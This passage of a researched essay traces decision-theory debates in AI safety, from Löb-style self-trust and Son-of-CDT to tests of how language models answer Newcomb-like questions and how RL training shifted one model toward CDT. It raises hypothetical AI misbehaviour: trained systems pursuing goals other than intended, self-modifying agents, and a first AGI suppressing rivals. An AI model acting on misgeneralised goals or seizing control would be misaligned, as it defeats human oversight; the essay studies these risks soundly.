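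Panigrahy and Sharan have since proved a related limit on machines that people trust. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Under these strict definitions, a system that is both accurate and trusted must fail at some problems that a human can easily and provably solve. The result does not apply to a system that makes occasional mistakes, just as the Löb obstacle does not apply to an agent that does not insist on proof.

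### Trusting a successor without a proof

People trust their future selves without proof, and a machine that reasoned with probabilities might do the same. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. His observation removed an objection to self-trust but did not show that any probabilistic agent would trust itself. Demski and colleagues prove that some would. They define an agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent given the chance.

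Demski and colleagues' easiest result concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no powerful agent could choose its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation, and an agent that did so would have no later decisions to trust.

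An agent that chooses one action at a time may have good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it has probability *p* of pressing green on the other occasion, the expected value of pressing green now is $10*p*, and that of pressing red is $5(1 − *p*). It therefore presses red whenever *p* is below one third, and may get only $5. It would do better if it rewrote itself to choose a complete policy.

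Demski and colleagues rule out traps like this by assumption. They also assume that a self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent can judge how good its best later choice will be before knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it can't predict its own later actions. It could still modify itself when indifferent, which a designer might want to prevent. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that such theorems are far from being useful in practice.

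To relax the assumptions, they start from logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published it in 2016. An agent might give a 10% probability to the trillionth digit of π being 7, and revise that figure as it calculates.

An agent's beliefs are ordinarily considered consistent if nobody can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept but that together are bound to lose it money. If an agent assigns a 60% probability to both a statement and its negation, a bookmaker can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents. The agent pays $1.20 and always gets back $1. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has calculated the answer to a problem can always win money from an agent that hasn't. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker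 with an easily computed strategy can exploit the agent without limit. Meeting this standard also gives an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs useful properties, which removes some paradoxes of self-reference.

Logical induction thus solved much of the problem of how to be uncertain about mathematics, but not the problem of how to act on that uncertainty. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything before it has done much computation. In 2023 Demski and Martín Soto combined updatelessness with logical induction, but Demski and colleagues say the result was not very good and led to no theorem about self-trust. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, Demski's current project uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress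 of an AI. He wants to know when the human one should trust the other.

A more practical approach does not require an agent to vouch for its own reasoning. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) describes programs that may change how they run only if each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker accepts. In her example, a program changes its own language so that applying a number to other numbers multiplies them, and "2 3 4" gives 24. The checker accepts this change because everything that worked before still gives the same result. It rejects a change that would double every numerical answer.

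Language models can now write such proofs along with the changes, so the labour that once limited formal methods to small programs is less of an obstacle. Fox's warning still applies, because someone must choose the property to prove. It is easy to state exactly what it means for old programs to still give their old results, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to still have the goals we intended.

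Many developers of self-modifying programs do without proofs. Developers of coding agents that edit their own code, for example, favour versions that score higher on programming tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Selecting versions by score gives no assurance about their goals, and it is an unreliable way to improve even the programming ability that the tests measure.

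### Systems that nobody specified

In 2013 Steinhardt and Amodei pressed Yudkowsky on the third premise. Amodei said everyone agreed that an advanced AI would be far more complicated than a Mars rover, and that the question was whether to respond by trying harder for formal guarantees or by thinking statistically. Steinhardt preferred the statistical approach. He said engineers can make strong assumptions about a rover's surroundings because space has so little in it. Muehlhauser replied that even the rover's engineers combined proof with testing, and that he wanted AI designers to do both.

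Yudkowsky accepted that statistical guarantees hold when new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but he expected that assumption to fail when a machine became superintelligent. Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so a machine that could not cope with change would never become intelligent. Amodei added that a badly built AI might well fail before it became dangerous, in which case safety and competence would partly go together.

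Their point holds better for beliefs than for goals. A program that starts to expect objects to fall upwards will soon make false predictions, so the rest of the system can detect the fault. As Yudkowsky put it, with beliefs "reality bites back". If a tenth of the program's utility function changes, no prediction fails. This is a good reason to doubt that a trained system will have the intended goals merely because it works well. It gives less support to specifying the goals by hand, because an error in a hand-written utility function would go unnoticed for the same reason.

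Paul Christiano had a more basic doubt, about whether good reasoning follows a simple procedure. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, summarised his views in 2017, and Rice and Manheim quote one of the intuitions she listed: "There are reasons to expect the details of reasoning well to be 'messy'." If he is right, an advanced AI may not be organised around an explicit step that lists actions, computes their expected utilities and takes the best. It might instead depend on many learned habits of thought that work well together but follow no simple rule. Designers could not then write out its procedure in advance, and a proof about an explicit expected-utility maximiser might not apply to it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for anyone to build further theories and working systems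 on them.

Supporters of the weak version can grant that real systems will be messy. In 2018, gsastry, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested that MIRI's researchers might think of an ideal reasoner as something like a Carnot engine, the perfect heat engine of thermodynamics. Nobody can build one, but the theory applies to every real engine. The commenter could also imagine AI systems so improvised that decision theory would hardly help us understand them.

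The analogy supports a modest form of the weak version. A Carnot engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin turns half its heat into work, so an engineer knows that no steam engine running between those temperatures can do better. But the engineer still has to inspect the steam engine to find out which pipe is likely to burst.

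## Must decision theory be settled before the AI is built?

Even someone who thinks decision theory has serious gaps may wonder why people, rather than the AI, have to fill them. In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked how decision theory fitted into SIAI's plans. The reader suggested that if the point was to work out how an AI should deal with other agents, "Let AI figure that out, it's going to be smarter than us anyway." Some fifteen years later Eli Tyre asked LessWrong much the same question. SIAI had expected to start with a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it was superintelligent. Many of its parts would be flawed at first, and it would find and replace them. Tyre did not see why its decision theory should be an exception. SIAI's researchers had noticed that some theories let others exploit an agent or stop it from cooperating, so a smarter machine could presumably notice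 this too and switch theories.

The best reply in 2011 was that an AI also makes a decision when it chooses how to improve itself, so it would use a faulty theory to decide how to repair that theory. Suppose the medical program from earlier judges every rule by how often it treats the sick and leaves the healthy alone. Its present rule leaves patients with a positive test untreated, which is correct by this standard for 90.8% of them. A rule that weighed costs would treat them all, because untreated disease costs 100 and treatment only 5, but it would be correct for 9.2%. The program would therefore reject the better rule, however much computing power it used to compare them.

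### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A CDT agent, which judges actions by what they cause, can see some of its own faults and has reason to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would become what he calls Son-of-CDT rather than adopt a logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes the timeless, updateless and functional theories. In his view, the decision theory a self-correcting agent settles on depends on the one it starts with. He compares this with utility functions, since a more intelligent agent has no reason to replace its goals with the ones its designers meant to give it.

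In Newcomb's problem, the successor a CDT agent builds depends on when the predictor reads the agent's code. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Monday, and the predictor will read its code on Tuesday before filling the boxes. Rewriting itself affects the prediction, so the agent builds a successor that takes one box, worth an expected $990,000, rather than one that takes both, worth an expected $11,000. Suppose instead that the predictor copied the code on Sunday, worked out what the agent would become, and filled the boxes that night. On Monday the agent then builds a successor that takes both boxes, because that successor will get $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box is full.

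Son-of-CDT therefore acts like an LDT agent towards anyone whose prediction the rewriting could have influenced, and like a CDT agent towards everyone else. Another rewrite on Wednesday would not remove this distinction, because by CDT's standards nothing done on Wednesday can improve what happened on Sunday. MIRI's researchers described a blackmailer who exploits this by working from source code obtained before the agent could change itself. CDT recommends paying, as does every procedure CDT would adopt in its place.

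### An opponent who wants $9.99

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI on nearly every other point, doubted that decision theory could determine humanity's future. He was more than 99% confident that a superintelligence with the right goals would bring a good outcome even if it started with CDT. He favoured moving effort from decision theory to problems such as how an AI can find, in its own model of the world, the things its goals refer to, like Soares's diamonds.

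Yudkowsky answered with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose a CDT agent proposes a split to an LDT agent that predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent, because a cent is better than nothing.

Before the game, the CDT agent could build a tougher successor to play in its place. Its winnings would depend on the opponent's policy:

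| Successor | Opponent holds out for $9.99 | Opponent settles for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives whatever the opponent requires | $0.01 | $5 |
| Never gives more than $5 | $0 | $5 |

An agent that takes the opponent's policy as fixed will build the first successor, which does a cent better against one of the opponent's policies and equally well against the other. The opponent predicts this, holds out for $9.99 and gets it. An LDT agent would reason that the opponent's policy depends on its own choice. It would see that it was choosing between a cent and $5, and build the tough successor.

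Cohen asked what would happen if the CDT agent came first, since it could surely replace itself with something unexploitable before a rival appeared. Yudkowsky said it could not. The CDT agent would expect a future LDT agent to keep refusing low offers even from a tough successor, so it would see no gain in building one. The LDT agent risks getting nothing if it does meet a tough successor, but it has a reason to keep refusing, because CDT agents that foresee the refusals will not build tough successors.

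For this to work, the opponent has to identify the descendants of CDT agents, and Cohen doubted that it could. At least one person has followed CDT, so every agent built from now on comes after a CDT agent. If that made them all descendants, an LDT agent would have to hold out against everyone. Cohen asked whether it would offer one cent to another LDT agent whose human designer had a CDT ancestor. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT was a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen thought it could be almost anything, because what a CDT agent builds depends on which opponents it expects. If LDT agents would treat any design fairly, a CDT agent will choose that one.

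Linda Linsefors, another participant, asked how the opponent would know the successor's history, since the successor would gain by hiding it. The successor would not have to hide it completely. If the opponent thinks the successor will give way with probability *q*, holding out is worth $9.99*q* on average, while settling is worth $5, so the opponent should hold out only if *q* is above 50.05%.

The threat is not specific to CDT either. In another discussion, one participant pointed out that an AI could also threaten war on any descendant of an AI designed with ideas from LessWrong. Such threats are worth making only against agents that give in. Yudkowsky's example gives good reason to expect CDT agents to give in when they cannot influence the threat, but much less reason to expect an opponent that can recognise their descendants and will refuse $5 from a tough descendant.

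Cohen separately objected that a first AGI with no limits on what it could do would prevent anyone from building a rival. Even a limited AGI would count as a success only if it could do the same, and after that a better decision theory would bring no further gain. He admitted that resting his case on this argument would concede a good deal. The argument also leaves out agents that the AI could not prevent, such as those built by distant civilisations. With a bad decision theory, the AI might lose nearly all the gains from trade with them. Those losses could be enormous, but our civilisation would have survived.

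### A limited first machine

Yudkowsky conceded that CDT might be good enough for a first AGI. He thought it should have a limited task that, once completed, would stop the next, unfriendly AGI from destroying the world three months later. A CDT agent could plausibly do this if it thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. CDT would be unsuitable for coherent extrapolated volition, his plan for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more, but he said nobody should attempt that with a first AGI anyway. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *What just happened*, by 2016 or earlier MIRI was moving, or had largely moved, from that older kind of Friendly AI to an AGI built for a particular task.

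He still wanted designers to understand LDT before building a CDT machine, so that they would know which restrictions it needed. He argued that someone who writes the most sophisticated program they can is not clever enough to debug it. For example, he would trust a programmer who understood the quicksort method of sorting a list but chose the simpler mergesort because it was easier to debug. He would have less trust in one who chose mergesort because it was the most advanced method they could grasp.

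This requires far less than a finished theory. The $10 example already shows why a CDT machine should not reason about distant agents that might make demands of it, and it can be understood without a theory of logical counterfactuals. By this standard, the work MIRI had published by 2018 may have been enough. The designers would still have to find a way to keep a capable machine from thinking about certain subjects, and decision theory offers no method for that.

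### Whether capable agents reach the same theory

Tyre's question assumes that enough intelligence would lead an AI to the right theory. One participant in the thread thought decision theories were more like values than like beliefs about facts, so that highly intelligent agents might never agree on one. EDT, which treats an action as evidence, also recommends rewriting itself, and its successor differs from CDT's. The cases of cooperating with a copy and of counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for $100 after a lost coin toss, separate the two successors from each other and from an agent that was updateless all along:

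| Situation | CDT's successor | EDT's successor | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy made after the rewriting | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A distant copy that already exists | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Counterfactual mugging, coin already seen | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

With the distant copy, an EDT agent treats its choice of successor as evidence that the copy is making the same choice. A CDT agent ignores this evidence because its choice cannot affect the copy. In the last row, both agents already knew they had lost the toss when they chose their successors, so neither saw any point in building one that pays.

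The participant suggested that designers might treat decision theory the way some researchers treat values. The AI would avoid acting on any theory people might reject after more thought, and would help people work out which theory to accept.

Another participant thought greater intelligence would almost certainly lead agents to cooperate with their copies, and preferred to compare decision theories with Bayesian beliefs. If one doctor gives a patient a 1% chance of having the disease from the earlier example and another gives her a 30% chance, four positive results from independent tests will make both at least 99% sure that she has it. A third doctor who started at zero stays at zero. Decision theories might likewise converge within classes, and perhaps all realistic minds belong to one class, though the participant admitted that nobody had studied this. The table partly supports both sides.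 The agents agree about copies made after the rewriting, and an AI that lasts will mostly meet agents that are newer than its rewriting. But CDT's successor has no reason to cooperate with the distant copy, however long it calculates.

The first participant also argued that forecasting what AIs will do requires only basic facts about existing theories, not a new theory. The reply was that very able people still disagree about these supposedly basic facts and nobody has described them formally. The defender of the research said that theorists study extreme cases because they are often easier than ordinary ones, and that confusion about CDT leads people to make bad predictions about how an AI's many copies would coordinate. Yet even this defender no longer expected more thought to produce quick breakthroughs. The work would have been a reasonable bet fifteen years earlier because the answer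 might have been straightforward, but so far it had not turned out to be.

### Committing too early

An AI that would eventually find a good decision theory could do serious damage before then. According to Tyre, Wei Dai had recently described this as the institute's original concern. An AI with the wrong theory might lose a commitment race or give in to an acausal threat, which is a threat from an agent it has no contact with but can reason about.

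*The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that learn about each other while deciding what to commit to. An agent that chooses the best action given what it knows will give way to any commitment it has already learned about. It therefore has a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible, which amounts to making many commitments at once. But an agent that commits before thinking much about game theory may choose a foolish commitment. If two agents splitting $10 each commit to taking no less than $9, both get nothing.

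One reply to the essay argued for distrusting any theory in which the first agent to commit gets $9, especially if the less intelligent agent wins. An agent can make such demands unprofitable by giving in only some of the time. If it accepts a demand for $9 with a probability below 5/9, the other side gets less than $5 on average and would have done better to propose an equal split. The essay's author agreed that properly rational agents would probably cope with such demands, but was not confident that the AGIs people build would be rational in that sense. Experts asked today to explain what rationality is would offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory.

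*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay, argues that a superintelligence with the right goals would solve the problem for us, although its author later noted a possibly fatal flaw in the proposed solution. If delay is safe, designers can build the AI without a solution, provided it makes no binding commitments until it has one. Yudkowsky's case for settling the theory early is most convincing if rivals are already committing themselves, because delay then puts the AI at a disadvantage.

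### An AI that can do philosophy

Dai saw the same dangers but reached a different conclusion. In 2019 he wrote that he did not expect human researchers to settle decision theory firmly enough in the foreseeable future. Whatever theory people chose, a superintelligent AI would still need to be able to find and fix flaws in it. Nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and a proposed definition might itself be flawed. Dai had earlier made a similar point about Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction on which AIXI relies. Both had looked very good at first and then turned out to be incomplete, so he did not see how a Friendly AI team could be confident that its own ideas would not turn out to be incomplete too.

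He therefore wanted an AI to use its superhuman computing power on philosophy first, and to continue until that work gave it reason to stop. He compared this to factoring a large number, where looking for a good algorithm is much easier than looking for the factors by hand.

Dai's proposal could avoid the problem that produces Son-of-CDT. A CDT agent chooses its successor by comparing what each candidate would cause. A philosopher who accepts CDT can be persuaded by an argument against it without first calculating whether changing her mind would have good effects. An AI that could do the same would not be limited to the theories its first theory recommends.

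A reader objected that this was circular, since people would need a safe AI to solve decision theory and would need to solve decision theory to make the AI safe. Dai saw no feasible alternative to leaving some of the philosophy to AI. He thought the result would be disastrous if superintelligent machines sped up everything except philosophy. He also suspected that a small error in an AI's way of doing philosophy would matter less than a small error in its decision theory, because more ways of doing philosophy would eventually lead to the right answer. People may well have started with an adequate way of doing philosophy, though they do not seem to have started with a decision theory close enough to the correct one to lead them to it.

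Yudkowsky had rejected proposals of this kind in 2012. He thought an AI could in principle answer a philosophical question that its designers could not, but that they were very unlikely to be able to know beforehand that the answer would be right. Philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the answer, and he expected that anyone who had the procedure could work out the answer with fairly little computing. His example of an implausible claim was that someone had written a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time. He had once tried to design an AI that would work out the correct metaethics while he was still confused about it, and he later concluded that the attempt had failed. He pointed out that Dai had found a promising decision theory long before finding any method for discovering decision theories, and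 did not think this was a coincidence.

His objection is strongest against one of the two approaches Dai had described, in which designers understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. In the other, the AI uses the minds of human philosophers, and the designers never learn what doing philosophy consists of. This second approach needs no specification, but the AI may inherit the philosophers' disagreements, including the one about Newcomb's problem.

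Dai himself considers bad philosophy by an AI a serious risk. In Tyre's thread he said he was less worried that an AI would settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long during a negotiation. The other agent would then have an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour, because the AI would see the commitment in the simulation and have to respond to it.

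There may also be no correct way of doing philosophy. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decision theory, thinks this would make human work on the subject more important. He argues that people would have to decide which approaches they endorse before delegating anything to more intelligent agents, since the agents could not discover the right approach for them.

All of this takes time, and Dai no longer expects there to be enough. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says early AI safety researchers made a clear mistake by not stressing how much might depend on a long pause in AI development. He thinks some of the problems may take several decades. In a comment to effective altruists, he suggested using a pause to work on metaphilosophy or to make AI better at philosophy. Yudkowsky and Dai disagree about who should finish decision theory, but both plans require careful people to do difficult work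 before somebody else builds a superintelligence.

### What machine-checked proofs can settle

AI systems have meanwhile become very good at another kind of abstract reasoning. In issue 480 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark describes how the start-up Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. The proof checker Lean verified every step.

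People can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that found it. They have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and Lean checks the rest. Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to this result, because it concerned questions that nobody knows how to specify, and the conjecture had an exact statement before any AI worked on it.

Parts of decision theory are like this too. An AI could prove that agents of a certain type would trust their successors, or extend the work on the Löb obstacle, the logical limit on an agent's trust in its own proofs. AI can now do much of the proving, though Yudkowsky expected that to be only 5% of the difficulty in his own research. It can also suggest definitions and conjectures, but people would have to judge for themselves whether a suggested definition of rational choice was good.

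Suppose an AI produced a Lean proof that updateless agents win more on average than any others across a precisely defined class of problems. Schwarz, who thinks the blackmailed man should pay his $1, could accept the whole proof and still recommend paying. He would deny that average winnings across problems the man does not face determine what is rational for the man to do now. Lean could not check that claim until someone had chosen a formal definition of "rational", and Schwarz and his opponents disagree about which definition to choose.

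AI could help more with finding faults. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to verify that the termite letter costs EDT agents $1,000 for nothing. A machine could search for similar cases much faster than people can, and people could check each one. They might still disagree about whether a loss counts against the theory, as they do with Newcomb's problem. The search also could not show that no faults remained, however many cases it found, which is why Dai wanted an AI that can keep correcting itself.

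The same difference affects how developers could train an AI to do philosophy. In mathematics, they can reward a system only when Lean accepts its proof, not when the proof merely looks right. They have no such checker for philosophical answers, so they would probably have to reward arguments that people find convincing, much as one of Nesov's readers once proposed for Friendly AI. This might make the system better at convincing people without necessarily making it better at philosophy.

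## What the AI systems built since 2010 show

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. A developer sets a network's billions of numbers, called weights, at random, then adjusts them until the network predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains the network further, usually by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people approve of or that a program confirms are correct. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished system chooses an action, and a developer can train the system without knowing about Newcomb's problem.

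AI since 2010 has developed much more as the practitioners expected than as SIAI planned. Yudkowsky hoped to finish a decision theory and run it as an AI, and nobody has done that. Legg expected someone to build powerful AI without waiting for a solution to the safety problem, and DeepMind, which he co-founded, became one of the leading developers. But the practitioners did not foresee everything. Goertzel had imagined artificial toddlers and robot maids, while the systems that worked learned mostly from text, which is closer to the data compression that one LessWrong participant recommended in 2011. Success in building capable machines also does not settle whether anyone can make them safe.

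### The argument after AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its neural networks, which had learned from human games and games against itself, selected moves to examine and evaluated the resulting positions. Around that time a LessWrong reader wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach.

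The evidence against him comes from essays he wrote in about 2007 and 2008, which critics were still quoting years later. He mocked outsiders for presenting neural networks as revolutionary when the idea had been around for three decades without producing general intelligence. He called himself "no fan of neurons" and wrote that a standard artificial network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. One critic argued that nobody who expected such networks to succeed would have written this.

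Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had attacked a slogan and made no forecast. They cited one of the same essays, which praised a robot that ran on about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation. The critic thought this example hurt the defence, because Yudkowsky admired the robot's builders for knowing exactly how their network worked, and nobody knows exactly how a language model works. Defenders also cited a 2010 discussion in which he could have said that the machine learning of the time could not lead to AGI, but did not. He said only that the projects advertising themselves as AGI failed immediately, and that a sensible academic with a piece of the solution would call it plain AI.

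Yudkowsky had also pointed out that a simple neural network can be mathematically identical to a Bayesian method. A single artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function. For the patient in the earlier medical example, the neuron can start from the logarithm of the prior odds of disease, ln(1/99), and add ln 10 for a positive test, which is ten times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one:

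−4.595 + 2.303 = −2.292

1 / (1 + e^2.292) ≈ 9.2%

The Bayesian network gave the same answer. Yudkowsky suspected that neural networks often worked because they had this sort of structure without their designers noticing, so he did not think them incapable in principle. But the equivalence is little help with a network of billions of weights, where nobody can say what most of the weights stand for.

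Another defender argued that the networks of 2007 did not point to the later successes, which needed further ideas. The defender added that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about a promising method because he thought it dangerous. The critic answered that Yudkowsky could in that case have said nothing, or published a coded prediction to reveal later. The defender accepted that the episode counted against Yudkowsky's judgement of what would work, but not necessarily against his judgement of what people could make safe.

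That seems about right. He never ruled neural networks out, but a reader of his essays would have expected little from them. His complaint about their safety has held up better. In a 2008 book chapter he called neural networks opaque and described a "nightmare scenario" in which the field has a stock of mature, powerful techniques that yield only unfriendly AI. Today's techniques are certainly powerful and opaque, but it is still disputed whether they fit that description.

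### MIRI's later course

A LessWrong reader suggested that MIRI study how neural networks generalise and predict which parts of the safety problem these networks would make easier. A participant replied that MIRI had built its reputation among decision theorists and mathematicians, so neural network researchers had little reason to trust its advice. Even if they did, the participant added, their incentives would still be to race for the next milestone.

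In 2016 MIRI added a second research programme, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, alongside its work on decision theory and logic. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most new research private by default. At the end of 2020 it reported that the main research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. That June its agent foundations team left to continue independently ("agent foundations" is the current name for theoretical work on reasoning and decision-making). MIRI said that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer expected such work to produce results in time to affect the outcome much.

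In September 2025 the two men published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. The essay *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case* summarises the book's main argument. Training rewards good behaviour but does not determine which internal mechanism produces it. Evolution, for example, selected for getting enough energy, partly by giving human ancestors a taste for sweet things. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. A trained AI might likewise pursue something that coincided with good behaviour during training but later does not.

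This is a version of the old complaint that people who produce a system by training do not know its goals, and it does not depend on any view about Newcomb's problem. The proposed remedy has changed, however. SIAI wanted to work out a safer design before anyone else built an AI, whereas MIRI now wants governments to stop everyone from building one. MIRI's retreat from agent foundations therefore shows only that the theory's strongest supporters thought they had run out of time, not that the theory was useless.

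Demski and others have continued this work. Sjölander has written out a causal model of Newcomb's problem and used it to compare CDT, EDT and his own theory. Another branch, infra-Bayesianism, is for agents that cannot assign a single probability to every event. Such an agent keeps a set of probability distributions and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result. A doctor who knew only that a patient's chance of disease was between 3% and 12% would compare a worst-case expected loss of 12 without treatment to a loss of 5 with treatment, and would treat the patient.

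*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) turns this theory into agents that learn. It discusses Newcomb's problem and argues that CDT and EDT both misdescribe the causal structure of the agent's surroundings in that case. This work brings agent foundations closer to machine learning than it was in 2010, when its theory had no programs to test. But no developer has announced a leading language model that works this way.

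### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

A model may pick up a decision theory from its training even if nobody has given it one. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test for this. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as questions about what CDT recommends in a given case, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitude, such as whether it would take one box or two.

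Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers also agreed more with EDT on the other questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in the company's models. Agreement with EDT also rose when a model used more computation to answer.

EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of these questions, so a model that seems to agree with one may be agreeing with the other. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. One of these cases was a variant of the termite letter, in which paying $100 million would be a sign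 that a company had avoided a $150 million scandal.

Only the 12 cases are informative, which is a small number. No expert had checked what FDT recommends on these questions, so the count relies on the model's own reading of the theory. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, looks less like a consistent FDT reasoner. The researcher Emery Cooper examined 17 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and judged that EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of them. Following FDT therefore could not explain most of the model's departures from EDT.

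It is also unclear why more capable models favour these answers. A model's general ability still predicted its attitude after researchers controlled for how well it understood a particular scenario. This is evidence against the explanation that all models share the same leaning and more capable ones apply it more reliably. Another possible explanation is that the models were trained on a lot of text from LessWrong. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll in which the major models all took one box, suggests this among other explanations. The correlation between ability and rejecting CDT is 0.97 across Anthropic's models but only 0.55 across OpenAI's, so something in a particular company's training may matter.

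The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answer. In one test of Newcomb's problem, Fable 5 took both boxes when asked normally, but one box when told to disregard what most philosophers think. A model that can recite the arguments for every theory may give whichever answer the wording seems to favor.

### Cooperating with a similar model

Games come closer to testing behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* put nine language models into the prisoner's dilemma, the game that the two copies faced earlier, and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Each model made every decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and the other eight models defected essentially every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60%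 and 80%.

EDT predicts a switch of this sort. Suppose cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. The paper proposes a rule for such games, in which a player who considers a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability *b*. Starting from mutual defection, switching to cooperation is worth

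*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1

which is positive when *b* is above one half. Starting from mutual cooperation, switching to defection is worth 2(1 − *b*), which is less than the 1 point already on offer when *b* is above one half. Under this rule, then, sufficiently similar players cooperate, and with *b* at zero the rule is the usual game-theoretic one and both defect.

GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, defected even at 100% similarity, often giving the CDT argument that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and never above that, which fits no decision theory in this report. The cooperative models did not need good evidence of similarity. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and models that read another model's reasoning consistently rated themselves as highly similar to it. A rival could exploit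 this by claiming to be similar and then defecting.

The models' written reasoning mostly gave their own payoff as the aim, so kindness does not explain the cooperation. Careful reasoning about one's own payoff favours cooperating with a copy and free-riding on strangers. This may help reconcile the cooperation with *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which found that models trained to reason at length contributed less in games where everyone shares the benefits of each player's contribution.

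### Training a model towards CDT

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, shows how training can change a model's decision theory without any mention of decision theory. The experiment used Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, and 32 stories with the payoffs given above. In one story, Kimi plays one of two stallholders at a fair, who must each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. A copy of Kimi with the same instructions plays the other. In a sample answer from before training, Kimi reasoned that its copy would do whatever it did, and held its price.

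In each round of training, Kimi answered a story 16 times. The researchers scored every answer by how well it did on average against the other 15, and then made answers with above-average scores more likely. Suppose eight of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and a defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors. The result would be different if the researchers had scored each answer against a copy giving the same answer:

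| Scoring rule | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Average against the other 15 answers | −0.07 | 1.07 |
| Against a copy that gives the same answer | 1 | 0 |

Under the rule the researchers used, training favours defection in every mixed group, even though the average score falls from 1 with full cooperation to 0 with full defection. After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed from CDT to EDT.

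The trained model expressed the new attitude inconsistently. It answered yes 18 times out of 20 when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, compared with none before training, but it never answered yes when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. The experiment was designed to produce the effect easily, and a company's ordinary training may encourage this attitude much less or have other effects that cancel it.

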